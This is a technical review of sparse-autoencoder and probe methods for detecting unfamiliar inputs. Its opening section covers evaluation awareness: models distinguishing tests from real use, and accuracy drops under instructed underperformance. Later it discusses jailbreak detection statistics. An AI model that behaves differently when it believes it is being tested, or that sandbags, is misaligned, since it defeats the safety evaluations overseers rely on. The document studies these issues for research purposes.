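Developers test models for dangerous behaviour before releasing them, and the results are less reliable if a model can tell a test from real use, an ability called evaluation awareness. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this ability in the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a larger open model from Meta.

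They built their preferred probe from pairs of short exchanges in which the model is asked whether it is being evaluated. The exchanges in each pair differ only in whether the answer is yes or no, and the probe's direction is the difference between the average activations for the two versions. On a separate benchmark of test and deployment prompts, the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for a count of special characters. The team chose the best of 80 layers using the same benchmark, so the probe's score is probably slightly inflated.

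They then applied the probe to four datasets that other researchers had built to study deception. It classified as tests 100% of the prompts about insider trading, 94% of those about deliberate underperformance, 81% of those about role-play and 37% of those about lying. The probe may partly track the format of an exam, since the prompts it classified as tests often contained more structure or formatting, and it could also classify mathematics questions from real users as tests.

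The causal role of this signal is less clear. Instructing the model to underperform on 1,000 multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe directions recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy. Steering with single SAE latents recovered up to 25%, while adding a sentence to the prompt about being in deployment recovered 83%. Latents with labels about deception or testing were among the most effective, but one labelled as Japanese emoticons recovered about 22%, which makes it doubtful that the better latents worked by changing how the model classified the setting.

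More recent evidence comes from Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. A natural language autoencoder replaces an SAE's latents with a written description. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, and a second turns the text back into an activation. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction, and the versions in the study accounted for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

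When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied the method to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating a conversation as a test, although its replies didn't mention this. Such descriptions were more common on evaluation transcripts than on real traffic, and less common after the team rewrote the prompts to be more realistic. A real signal would produce this pattern, but the researchers have no ground truth to check it against. The descriptions also sometimes contain false claims about the text, though the general theme is usually right.

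Neither result shows that a model represents a prompt as unlike its training data. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a prompt x is a test is

P(test | x) = p(x | test) P(test) / p(x)

and familiarity, with all of the training data as the reference distribution, depends on p(x). If a prompt becomes a thousand times rarer among both tests and other text, p(x) also falls by a factor of a thousand, but P(test | x) stays the same. A school exam question looks very much like a test and is also very familiar, since the web is full of them. An error log from an obscure machine, pasted in by a real user, is unfamiliar but doesn't look like a test.

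Tests may be especially common in post-training, where developers give models many graded exercises. A test-like prompt could then be more familiar to the model than an ordinary user's message. Evaluation awareness is closer to OOD detection with real user traffic as the reference distribution. A developer might well want to detect inputs unlike user traffic, but a latent for evaluation awareness could be inactive on strange text from a real user.

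The table compares the signals by what they track and how researchers found them. Only two of them came from SAEs.

| Signal | What it appears to track | Found by an SAE? | Did intervention change behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known- and unknown-entity latents (Ferrando and colleagues; Che and Li) | Whether the model can recall facts about a name | Yes | Strongly with very large edits, barely at natural values |
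| Default-refusal circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku | Whether a name or topic is known well enough to answer | No, by a cross-layer transcoder | Mostly yes, with large edits |
| Spread of activity over neurons (*Does Bielik Know What It Doesn’t Know?*) | Whether a name is famous | No | Evidence is observational |
| Uncertainty latent in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma chat model (Ferrando and colleagues) | Likely errors, or text about missing information | Yes | Evidence is observational |
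| Entropy neurons (Stolfo and colleagues) | Confidence in the next token, whatever the cause | No, from the model's weights | Yes: confidence changed, usually without changing the top choice |
| Token-frequency neurons (Stolfo and colleagues) | How far predictions depart from overall token frequencies | No, from the effects of changing neurons | Yes: predictions moved towards or away from those frequencies |
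| Test-versus-deployment probes (Nguyen and colleagues) | Whether a prompt resembles a test | No, by linear probes | Very little; separately chosen SAE latents had a partial effect |
| Written descriptions of activations (Fraser-Taliente and colleagues) | Whether the model treats a conversation as a test | No, by a natural language autoencoder | Evidence comes from changing prompts, which changed the signal |

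## How can a sparse autoencoder be turned into a score for unfamiliar input?

For every token, an SAE produces thousands of latent values and a reconstruction error, and a detector must reduce these to a single number. It could use the value of one latent, count the active latents, measure the error, weight latents by how rarely they activate, or compare the whole pattern of latents with a normal one. Each method rests on a different assumption about how unfamiliar text changes a model's activations.

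### Reading a single latent

The simplest score is how strongly one latent activates. Using it assumes that the model has a familiarity feature and that the SAE has learned a latent for it. This is the only score described here that provides direct evidence about the representation claim. It also makes the use claim easier to test, because researchers can remove a single latent alone. The other scores combine many latents or measure the SAE's own error, so even a perfect AUROC from one of them would support only the separability claim.

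A latent for general familiarity would be active on much of ordinary text. The sparsity penalty discourages such frequent activity, but SAEs still learn some latents that behave this way. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) studied latents that are active on more than 10% of tokens, mostly in Gemma 2 2B. When they removed these latents' directions from the activations and trained a new SAE, it learned far fewer frequent latents. Removing the directions of an equally large set of rarer latents did not have this effect. The frequent latents therefore seem to reflect something in the model's activations, not just a flaw in SAE training.

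Many of these latents come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to describe a quantity that varies in both directions along a line. If a model represents familiarity as such a quantity, we might expect one latent to be active on familiar text and its partner on unfamiliar text.

Sun and colleagues found a pair of features whose combined activation correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's next-token prediction. Removing the pair lowered that entropy. The effect shrank when they held the normalisation step constant, and the same was true of the entropy neurons in GPT-2. This is evidence that the model represents and uses a signal related to uncertainty, which isn't the same as unfamiliarity.

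Choosing the latent is also a problem. Among 65,536 latents, some will separate any two sets of text by chance or because of an irrelevant difference. In one experiment in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), a language model ranked latents by how relevant their written descriptions were to a classification task. The latent it ranked last had the highest AUROC on a test set that differed from the training data. The description may have been poor, or the latent may have picked up a quirk of the test set. A fair test of a familiarity latent would use one kind of unfamiliar text, such as typos, to choose the latent and another, such as contract law, to evaluate it.

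### Measuring reconstruction error

The second kind of score is the reconstruction error ‖x − x̂‖². It relies on the error being larger for activations unlike those the SAE was trained on.

Even on familiar text, the error is well above zero. It falls as SAEs get wider, but *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* cites evidence that it levels off at a constant above zero. A detector therefore needs to compare each error with a typical one. Dividing each error by s, the median error on the SAE's training data, gives 1 for a typical training token and 2 for a token with twice that error.

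This ratio doesn't correct for the length of the activation. If one activation is twice as long as another and the SAE loses the same proportion of each, the longer one has four times the squared error. A token could score highly just because its activation is long. Dividing the error by ‖x‖² would prevent this, but it would also discard the length, which might be informative.

### Counting active latents

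Using the active-latent count as a score assumes that an SAE needs more latents to describe an unfamiliar activation. *Interpretability as Compression* (Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, 2024) provides a way to think about this through *description length*, the number of bits needed to send an activation to someone who already has the SAE's decoder. You send only the active latents, which the recipient uses to rebuild an approximate copy of the activation.

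For each active latent, you need to say which of the D latents it is, which takes log₂ D bits, and how strong it is, which takes B bits. With L0 active latents, the description length is at most about

L0 (B + log₂ D)

In a public SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, about 65 are active on an average token. Identifying an active latent takes 14.6 bits and recording its strength takes 7, so each one needs 21.6 bits and the full description of a token needs about 1,405 bits. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision would take 5,376 bits, although that would also preserve the information the SAE loses. If every active latent takes the same number of bits, ranking tokens by description length is the same as ranking them by their number of active latents.

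The count depends on the SAE as well as the text, so counts from different SAEs are not comparable. One SAE might have separate latents for "red" and "car", while another also has a latent for "red car" and uses one latent where the first uses two. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that adding such a combined latent always lowers the average count but doesn't always shorten the description.

The number of active latents is uninformative for a single token in a top-k SAE because it is always k. It can vary in a JumpReLU SAE, a design described in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026). A JumpReLU SAE sets a latent to zero if it falls below a learned threshold, and its training penalises the average number of active latents without fixing the number for each token. Because the thresholds remove weak activations, this design could also help test whether the extra latents on unfamiliar text are only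 weakly active.

### Weighting latents by rarity

A plain count of active latents gives a latent that is active on one in ten tokens the same weight as one that is active on one in a thousand. A rarity score gives the rarer latent more weight, on the assumption that text is unfamiliar if it activates latents that are rarely active on normal text.

The appropriate weight follows from a standard result in information theory, that the ideal length of a message is −log P, where P is the probability of what it describes. Suppose latent i is active on a share pᵢ of the training tokens. Reporting that it is active costs −log pᵢ, and reporting that it is inactive costs −log(1 − pᵢ). The extra cost of finding it active is the difference:

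−log pᵢ + log(1 − pᵢ) = log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

If aᵢ is 1 when latent i is active and 0 otherwise, the total cost of reporting which latents are active is

Σᵢ aᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) − Σᵢ log(1 − pᵢ)

The second sum is the same for every input, so dropping it leaves the ranking unchanged.

The reference distribution for the rarity score is the text used to measure pᵢ, which may not be the model's training data. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) measures how often each latent is active in each language and uses the differences to find latents specific to one language. If pᵢ were measured on an English corpus, a latent for Polish would look very rare, and Polish text would get a high rarity score even if the model had seen a lot of Polish in training.

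### The energy score

Suresh and colleagues combine reconstruction error with a weighted sum of active latents in their energy score:

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

They justify the formula by description length, arguing that an input is unlikely under the training distribution if it takes many bits to explain, either because it activates many latents or because the SAE leaves a large error. We can check how closely the formula follows from this idea by deriving the code for the whole activation.

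A complete message would list the active latents, their strengths and the remaining error. Ramírez and Sapiro (2011), in *An MDL framework for sparse coding and dictionary learning*, worked out codes of this kind for images. If the error in each coordinate is independent Gaussian noise with variance σ², then −log P for the error is ‖x − x̂‖²/2σ² plus a constant. Adding the cost of the latents gives

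L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/2σ² + Σᵢ aᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ) + (cost of the strengths) + constant

The energy score has the same general form but differs in two ways. First, it divides the error by s instead of 2σ². For an activation with n coordinates, Gaussian errors have an average squared size of nσ², so s is roughly nσ². The error term in the code would then be about n/2 times the one in the energy score, or 256 times for the TinyStories model, whose activations have 512 coordinates.

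A weight that large would rely too heavily on the Gaussian assumption, which real SAE errors don't fit. The forum post *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological* reports that replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction changed the model's predictions roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original. If the errors were Gaussian noise with no preferred direction, the two replacements should have had similar effects.

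Second, the energy score multiplies each latent's weight by its strength zᵢ, whereas the code uses only aᵢ. Ramírez and Sapiro encode strength separately. In the simplest version of their model, strengths follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so a strength of z has a code length of z/m + log m. A stronger activation still needs a longer code, but the increase depends on m and not on how rare the latent is. Multiplying strength by rarity may work well in practice, but it doesn't follow from the description-length argument.

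### A worked example

Suppose an SAE has three latents, active on 10%, 1% and 0.1% of training tokens. With natural logarithms, their weights are log 9 = 2.20, log 99 = 4.60 and log 999 = 6.91.

An ordinary token has latent strengths of (2, 0.5, 0) and an error that is 0.9 times the median. Its energy score is

0.9 + 2 × 2.20 + 0.5 × 4.60 + 0 × 6.91 ≈ 7.6

An odd token has strengths of (1, 0.5, 1) and an error ratio of 1.8:

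1.8 + 1 × 2.20 + 0.5 × 4.60 + 1 × 6.91 ≈ 13.2

The odd token scores 5.6 higher than the ordinary token. Its larger error adds 0.9 and the rarest latent adds 6.9, while the most common latent subtracts 2.2 because it activates more weakly than on the ordinary token.

### What the formula implies

Larger activations raise the energy score even when the input is ordinary. If the latents on the ordinary token were twice as strong and its error ratio stayed at 0.9, it would score 14.3, above the odd token. The balance between the two terms also depends on the scale of a model's activations. If we multiplied every activation by ten and adjusted the SAE to match, the error ratio would stay the same but the latent term would be ten times as large.

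Suresh and colleagues say that their normalisation puts the two terms on a similar scale, but this seems doubtful. The error term is defined to be 1 for a training token with the median error, yet the clean TinyStories text had a mean energy score of 527.9. If they applied the formula as written, nearly all of that score must come from the latents, unless a few tokens had enormous errors. The energy score may therefore mostly measure how strongly latents are active, weighted by rarity.

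A latent that is active on more than half of the training tokens has a negative weight, so activating it lowers the score. For a latent with p = 0.9, the weight is −2.20. This makes sense if the latent tracks familiarity, because text that doesn't activate it should score higher. Negative weights are probably uncommon, though, since Sun and colleagues describe even frequent latents as typically active on 10% to 50% of tokens, which gives weights between 2.20 and 0.

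The weight also depends on whether p is a share of tokens or a share of texts. A latent for a common word might be active on 5% of tokens but in 99% of stories. Its weight would be 2.94 using the share of tokens and −4.60 using the share of stories. The score for a token should use the share of tokens.

A latent that was never active on the training data has p = 0, so its weight is infinite. This is a problem because the activation of such a latent could be the clearest sign of unfamiliar text, and these latents can be numerous, as they were in the largest SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet. One solution is to set a minimum for p, such as one divided by the number of tokens sampled, which gives a maximum weight of 16.1 for ten million tokens. The choice of minimum matters because a single strong activation could still dominate the score.

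The formula also treats latents as independent. If two latents are nearly always active together, the second adds little new information, but the score still includes its full weight. The score also misses unusual combinations of latents, which is a more serious error for a detector. Suppose an SAE has one latent for dragons and another for tax returns, both fairly common in its training data but never active on the same token. A token that activates both might be very unusual, but the energy score would add nothing for the combination.

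### Comparing the whole pattern with a normal one

A detector can look for unusual combinations by storing a typical pattern of latents and measuring how far a new input departs from it. It assumes that normal inputs have similar patterns, or at least fall into groups that do. Karmacharya and colleagues did this for images with the cosine similarity

z · μ / (‖z‖ ‖μ‖)

where μ is the average latent vector for the class the network predicts. They averaged the similarity over several layers and flagged an image if the result fell below a threshold. Their SAEs were top-k, which causes no difficulty here because the measure depends on which latents are active and in what proportions.

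Cosine similarity does not depend on the overall strength of the activations. If we take the ordinary token's latents, (2, 0.5, 0), as the normal pattern, that token has a similarity of 1, even if all its latents double. The odd token has a similarity of 0.73. Cosine similarity therefore avoids the energy score's sensitivity to large activations, but it doesn't explicitly weight latents by rarity, so a weak activation of a very rare latent barely changes it.

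To use this method on a language model, researchers would need a substitute for the classes. A single average over all training text would be easy to compute, but most individual tokens would probably be quite unlike it. Researchers could instead group similar texts and compare a new text with the nearest group's average. A passage about both dragons and tax returns might match no group well. Similarly, a detector could look for latents that don't usually follow those active in the previous layer.

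### From tokens to texts

These scores all apply to individual tokens, but a detector usually has to judge a whole text. For the energy score, Suresh and colleagues take the mean over the text's tokens. The mean is stable and doesn't automatically grow with length, but it can hide a brief anomaly. If 99 tokens score 7.6 and one scores 13.2, the mean is 7.66. The highest token score would reveal the unusual token, but a longer text is more likely to contain a high score by chance.

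The count is the number of distinct latents active anywhere in the text. A latent that is active on 20 tokens counts once, so this measures the variety of latents rather than the average number per token. It can vary even in a top-k SAE. With k = 50, a text of 100 tokens could activate anywhere from 50 to 5,000 distinct latents. But longer texts usually activate more, so a fair comparison needs texts of equal length. The TinyStories experiment meets this condition because the typos didn't change the number of characters and the model treats each character as a token.

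For jailbreaks, they used only the last token of the prompt. A transformer carries information forward from earlier tokens, so the last token's activation can reflect the whole prompt just before the model replies. But it may miss an anomaly in earlier tokens, and one token gives a noisier score than an average over many. They also counted how many of the 100 latents most correlated with jailbreak success were active at that token. Unlike the plain count, this score needs labelled examples to select the latents.

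### Setting a threshold

The simplest way to turn a score into a decision is to measure its mean μ and standard deviation σ on normal texts, then flag any text that scores above μ + kσ. If the scores follow a normal distribution, about 2.3% of normal texts exceed the threshold at k = 2 and about 0.13% at k = 3. Suresh and colleagues found false alarm rates close to these on clean stories. If the scores have a long upper tail, this rule produces more false alarms than expected, and a percentile threshold is safer, such as the score that 99% of normal texts fall below. Ideally, the SAE should not have seen those texts in training, because its errors on new text may be slightly larger.

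The best value of k depends on the kind and severity of the shift, so finding it requires OOD examples. In the test with typos in 80% of words, k = 1 caught every corrupted text but wrongly flagged 14.8% of the clean ones. Accuracy was highest at k = 2, at 98.8% with clean and corrupted texts weighted equally. Someone building a detector with only normal examples can instead set k by the false alarm rate they will tolerate and accept whatever detection rate results.

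A *one-class support vector machine* (SVM) can set a threshold using several measurements at once. It represents each normal text as a point, for example with its count and its error as coordinates, and learns a boundary around most of the points. In a common version, it scores a new point x by

g(x) = Σⱼ αⱼ exp(−γ‖x − xⱼ‖²) − ρ

where the xⱼ are normal examples, γ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance, and training chooses the weights αⱼ and the cut-off ρ. A point far from all the normal examples has a negative score, and the detector flags it. A separate setting limits the share of training points that may fall outside the boundary. An SVM could flag a text whose count and error are each within the normal range but rarely occur together, which two separate thresholds would miss.

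Suresh and colleagues used a one-class SVM to distinguish successful jailbreaks from unsuccessful ones. Its only input was the number of additional active latents, and it classified about 68% of the prompts correctly. The normal examples were presumably the unsuccessful jailbreaks, which are not typical of ordinary text. If the count covered only the latents they had selected for their correlation with success, the detector also relied indirectly on labels. With a single number as input, a one-class SVM works much like an ordinary threshold, except that it can also flag texts with unusually few active latents.

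## Do these scores rise when text departs from what the model was trained on?

In the experiments so far, both the active-latent count and the energy score rise on unfamiliar text. The result is clearest for a small model trained on data with almost no typos, and harder to interpret for Llama 3.1 8B, whose training data surely contained many. Nearly all the evidence comes from one research group.

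### A small model that had never seen a typo

The TinyStories model that Suresh and colleagues trained is a version of GPT-2 with 25 million parameters and eight layers. It learned from 650 million single-character tokens, and each layer has its own SAE. (They give the width of these SAEs as 4,096 latents in one place and 2,048 in another.)

To corrupt a story, they picked a percentage of its words at random and, in each one, swapped two neighbouring letters, replaced a letter with one beside it on the keyboard, or changed the capitalisation of some or all of the letters. "Dragon" could become "Dargon", "Dragom" or "dRAGON".

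They did this to 50 stories from the validation set, with 50 random sets of typos at each level of corruption. At layer 6, the number of distinct latents active over a story rose almost linearly with the share of corrupted words, and was nearly 30% higher when every word had a typo. The average hardly changed from one random set of typos to another, so the particular typos matter little. This doesn't measure how much the increase varies between stories.

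The count could also rise because corrupted text is more varied. A story that mentions a dragon ten times probably activates many of the same latents each time, whereas ten different misspellings might activate ten partly different sets. A clean story with an unusually wide vocabulary could have a high count for the same reason. The energy score also rose, and variety affects it less because it is an average over tokens.

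| Model and layer | Text | Mean energy score | Change from clean stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2, layer 6 | Clean TinyStories | 527.9 | |
| Small GPT-2, layer 6 | The same stories, typos in 50% of words | 568.7 | +7.7% |
| Small GPT-2, layer 6 | More modern English poetry | 558.0 | +5.7% |
| Small GPT-2, layer 6 | Shakespeare | 600.4 | +13.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | Clean TinyStories | 771.8 | |
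| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 19 | The same stories, typos in 80% of words | 858.9 | +11.3% |

The clean stories in the small model's baseline came from its training set, while the poems and Shakespeare were not in that set. This probably explains little of the difference in scores, because the model trained on each passage only about once. Its training ran for 10,000 steps on batches of 64 sequences of 1,024 characters, or about 655 million tokens.

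Stories with typos in half their words scored higher than the poems, although the poems presumably differ more from TinyStories in vocabulary and subject. The model reads one character at a time, so a typo creates a letter sequence that almost never occurred in training, while an unfamiliar word in a poem still follows English spelling. The energy score may therefore respond more to spelling than to subject matter, at least in this model. None of these tests changes only the content, as a page of contract law in correctly spelled modern prose would.

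The results don't depend on one particular SAE. Suresh and colleagues repeated the energy measurements with SAEs trained from three other sets of random starting weights and found nearly identical distributions.

With typos in 80% of words, different layers mostly flagged the same stories. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.866 and 0.984 for every pair of layers. High agreement is almost inevitable when the task is this easy, though. If two layers each classify 98.8% of an evenly split set correctly, they must agree on at least 97.6% of it, so kappa is at least about 0.95. Agreement at 20% typos would be stronger evidence that the layers pick up the same signal.

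### How many of the alarms would be right

With typos in 80% of words, a threshold two standard deviations above the mean passes 97.7% of clean samples and flags 99.8% of corrupted ones. Suppose that only 1% of inputs in use are OOD. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a flagged input really is OOD is

(0.01 × 0.998) / (0.01 × 0.998 + 0.99 × 0.023) ≈ 0.30

Out of 10,000 inputs, the detector would flag all or nearly all of the 100 OOD ones, along with about 228 normal ones, so only about 30% of its alarms would be right. At three standard deviations, it would flag about 89 OOD inputs and 20 normal ones, so about 82% of its alarms would be right, but it would miss 11 OOD inputs. Which threshold is better depends on what happens after an alarm. Having a person review 328 inputs may be acceptable, but refusing 228 ordinary requests probably isn't.

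The scores detect milder corruption less well. At 20% typos, the scores of clean and corrupted stories overlapped considerably, and the energy score's AUROC was 0.815, compared with 0.999 at 80%. If both sets of scores were normally distributed with the same spread, an AUROC of 0.815 would put their means about 1.3 standard deviations apart, and the two-standard-deviation threshold would catch only about 23% of the corrupted stories. If 1% of inputs were OOD, about one in eleven flagged inputs would actually be OOD. These estimates are rough, but they show how much the headline result depends on a very high typo rate, when few people misspell even one word in five.

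### Does the model learn more from high-scoring text?

If a high energy score means a text is unfamiliar to the model, the model should learn more by training on it. Suresh and colleagues divided the corrupted stories into ten equal groups by energy score and fine-tuned the small model separately on each group. They left the typos out of the loss so that the model would learn to read typos without learning to produce them. They then measured the loss on 790,000 tokens of corrupted validation text drawn from all ten levels.

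When stories were ranked by their layer 6 scores, training on those above the 70th percentile gave a final loss more than 3% lower than training on the lowest tenth. With typos in 80% of words, training on the highest tenth also took only two-thirds as many steps to match the loss reached by training on the lowest tenth. This is useful evidence because the loss measures the model's performance, whereas the energy score partly reflects the SAE's errors. The score is at least related to something the model has yet to learn.

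The relationship isn't steady, however. At layer 6 and 80% typos, the gains levelled off after the seventh group, and in some middle layers the middle groups were the most useful. The high-scoring stories might also just contain more severe typos, since reversing the capitalisation of a whole word changes every letter, while a keyboard slip changes one. If so, counting altered characters might select much the same stories without an SAE. Repeating the experiment on Llama produced minimal gains, perhaps because Llama had already learned to read typos.

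### Typos in a model trained on the web

Llama's energy scores for clean and corrupted stories overlapped more than the small model's. Suresh and colleagues attribute this to Llama's larger and more varied training data, which makes typos more familiar to it. We would expect this if the score tracked familiarity, but the two models also differ in size, tokens and SAE, so the comparison is only suggestive.

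They also added typos to the questions in MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. With typos in 5% of words, Llama's accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0%. Two OpenAI models lost less. GPT-4o mini fell from 82.1% to 74.9%, and GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of GPT-5-thinking-nano's reasoning traces suggested that it had detected the typos. The number of active latents in Llama rose with the typo rate. Activations were not available for the other two models.

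To check that memorised questions hadn't caused this, they used MMLU-CF, a version of the exam designed to avoid contamination from training data. With typos in 75% of words, Llama's accuracy fell from 53.7% to 46.3% and its active-latent count rose by up to 10.2%. The 7.4-point loss is about half of what Llama lost on the original exam with typos in only 5% of words, so the amount of corruption can't be the only thing that determines the loss. The results from the two exams are little evidence that the extra latents cause the errors, because both could easily have a common cause.

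One possible common cause is how Llama divides text into tokens. Unlike the small model, it usually has a single token for a common word, and a typo can break that word into several tokens. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (Tsuji, Hiraoka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "young", which is one token, and "youneg", which becomes "you" and "neg". *TokSuite* (2025), which compares tokenizers, reports that tokenizers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be more vulnerable to typos.

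More tokens usually mean more distinct latents, even if none of the tokens is unusual. If the number of distinct latents grew with the square root of the number of tokens, a 21% increase in tokens would produce the whole 10% rise on MMLU-CF. Typos in three-quarters of the words could plausibly add that many tokens by splitting words into fragments. This splitting may also explain part of the fall in accuracy, since *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (2025) found that models generally do better on a range of language tasks when every word in the input is a single token. The energy score doesn't automatically rise with the number of tokens, but it could change if word fragments tend to score differently from whole words.

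Tsuji and colleagues controlled for word splitting by pairing each input that had a typo with a correctly spelled version that had the same number of tokens, for example by splitting "young" into "y" and "oung". The same control would work for an SAE, but Suresh and colleagues do not report one for Llama. If the count rose by 10% with typos and 8% with correctly spelled but split words, most of the effect would come from splitting. The control may be slightly too strict, because "y" followed by "oung" would also be rare in Llama's training data.

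### Are the extra latents a mistake?

In a lay summary of their work, Suresh and colleagues describe the additional latents as "unnecessary, spurious concepts", but the count alone doesn't show that they are. The misspelling "dargon" might activate extra latents because it triggers irrelevant concepts, or because those latents help the model identify the word as "dragon".

Tsuji and colleagues found some evidence for the second possibility, though in neurons rather than SAE latents. They asked models to name a word from its definition, and looked for neurons that were more active on definitions with typos than on either the clean or the split versions. In Gemma 2 2B, switching off the top 0.5% of these neurons lowered accuracy on definitions with one typo from 86% to 73%. Accuracy was 87% when the same number of random neurons were switched off, so the extra activity was helping the model.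 In three sizes of Gemma 2, more of these neurons were active in the early middle layers when the model answered correctly despite the typo than when it failed.

Switching off the neurons in Gemma 2 2B also reduced accuracy on definitions without typos, from 100% to 84%, so the neurons are not specific to typos and seem to process grammar or word forms more generally. Some of the extra SAE latents may likewise be part of ordinary processing that misspelled text needs more of. Researchers could call these latents spurious only if removing them improved the model's answers.

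### Jailbreaks as unfamiliar input

In the jailbreak experiment, the reference distribution is Llama's safety training data. Suresh and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B 9,938 adversarial prompts, and another language model judged that 4,571 succeeded. At the last token of the prompt, successful jailbreaks activated more latents than unsuccessful ones. The one-class detector's accuracy was 67.8%, a modest improvement over the 54% achieved by labelling every prompt "unsuccessful".

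The difference was larger among the 100 latents most correlated with success. On average, 10.2 of them were active on a successful jailbreak and 5.3 on an unsuccessful one. But the team chose these latents for that correlation, which guarantees some difference. Even if none of the SAE's 65,536 latents were related to success, the 100 highest correlations across 9,938 prompts would average about 0.03 by chance. At these levels of activity, that could produce a gap of up to about 1.7 latents if the team selected and compared the latents on the same prompts. The observed gap of 4.9 is too large for chance alone to explain, but the true difference is probably smaller. The higher count over all latents is better evidence because it involves no selection.

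Even that count doesn't show that successful jailbreaks are less familiar to the model. Suresh and colleagues deliberately left out harmless prompts, so there is no ordinary conversation for comparison. The last token also comes immediately before the reply, so its activations may already reflect what the model will write. A refusal is short and formulaic, while complying with an adversarial prompt often means inventing characters and a plot. The extra latents could come from this difference in replies. If so, the same difference should appear between harmless requests for a story and harmless requests for a one-line answer.

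The fine-tuning that moved Llama's latents towards the pattern for unsuccessful jailbreaks cut the overall jailbreak success rate from 46% to 7%. MMLU accuracy fell by only 0.09%, and the model wrongly refused 3.0% of harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, compared with 3.5% before, so it had not simply learned to refuse everything. But because that pattern also precedes a refusal, the training could have taught the model to refuse jailbreak prompts whether or not they were unfamiliar. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals to the same prompts would have been a natural comparison.

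### Noisy transcripts

Suresh and colleagues tried the same kind of fine-tuning on question answering, this time to improve answers instead of producing refusals. Spoken-SQuAD pairs clean passages with speech recognition transcripts of them, which contain misheard words and broken grammar. They trained Llama on 5,000 pairs to bring its latents on the noisy passages closer to the average for the clean ones, then measured how often its answers exactly matched the correct ones on 5,351 other questions.

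Accuracy on the noisy transcripts rose from 49.45% to 58.33%, close to the 59.97% the original model achieved on clean text. But accuracy on clean text also rose, to 67.88%, so the gap between clean and noisy accuracy narrowed by less than one point, from 10.52 to 9.55. With 5,351 questions, each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so chance could account for the narrowing.

Most of the improvement therefore had little to do with correcting a shift away from familiar text. The fine-tuning may have made the model more likely to reply with a short phrase from the passage, which an exact-match score rewards. The training target is also a single average over many clean passages, so it contains little information about the correct text of any particular noisy passage.

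### Shuffled words and independent evidence

An earlier experiment avoids the problem of split words. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of ordinary text and gave it to Pythia-160m, a small open model trained on the Pile. Shuffling leaves each word intact, so it should change the number of tokens very little. The number of active latents still rose, most at layer 9, where shuffling single words added 81 on average. Shuffling the text in blocks of up to 30 words added fewer. Shuffling small patches of photographs produced a similar pattern in an image model, with a peak of 38 extra latents at layer 6.

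These results make it less likely that token splitting explains the whole effect in Llama. They do less to separate unfamiliarity from uncertainty, because the next word in shuffled text is almost impossible to predict. Shuffled text is also a far more extreme shift than a few typos.

The same study links latents to errors on ordinary text. When the chat version of an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model summarised 1,006 articles, the latents active on an article predicted with 73% accuracy whether its summary would be more or less faithful than the median. Setting ten of these latents to zero lowered the average hallucination score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72, on a scale from 0 to 1. Part of this fall may be regression to the mean, because those summaries were chosen for their very high scores. The experiment suggests that some latents affect errors, but the ten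 were chosen because they predict hallucination, and nothing indicates that they track how familiar an article is.

The two studies share several authors, including Suresh, so the earlier one is not an independent replication. No other group seems to have published a replication of the 2026 results or a reply to them. The closest independent work is Jin and colleagues' study of activation concentration, which found a small effect in the models trained on artificial facts. In the largest of these models, the top 10% of coordinates held 45.7% of an activation's squared size on memorised facts and 46.2% on OOD ones. The smaller models showed no clear trend. In pretrained models, the effect was strongest in the last layers, whereas shuffling had its largest effect in the middle layers. This difference also suggests that the two methods measure different things.

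## Can detectors that see only normal inputs use sparse features to flag the rest?

Detectors trained only on normal inputs can flag many unusual ones using SAE latents, but established methods without an SAE often do about as well. In the studies of language models, "normal" means a permitted topic or a set of trusted examples, not the model's own training data.

### Learning which latents follow one another

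A company that builds an assistant for one subject may want it to refuse requests about anything else. Shaheen and Mendelson (2026), in *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions*, tested a detector for this purpose on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. They trained it only on texts about the permitted topic, using existing SAEs with about 16,000 latents per layer.

The detector first reduces a text to ten latents per layer. At each layer, it averages each latent's strength over the text's tokens, discards latents that are active on a large share of general text, and keeps the ten strongest of the rest. It records which ten these are but not how strong they are.

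It then counts pairs in the permitted texts. Let C(i, j) be the number of texts in which latent i is among the ten at one layer and latent j is among the ten at the next. The estimated probability that j follows i is

p(j | i) = (C(i, j) + α) / (N(i) + αD)

where N(i) is the sum of C(i, j) over all j, D is the number of latents per layer, and α is a constant that keeps unseen pairs from having a probability of zero. For a new text, ten latents at one layer and ten at the next make 100 pairs. The detector averages −log p(j | i) over these pairs, and then over all the layers.

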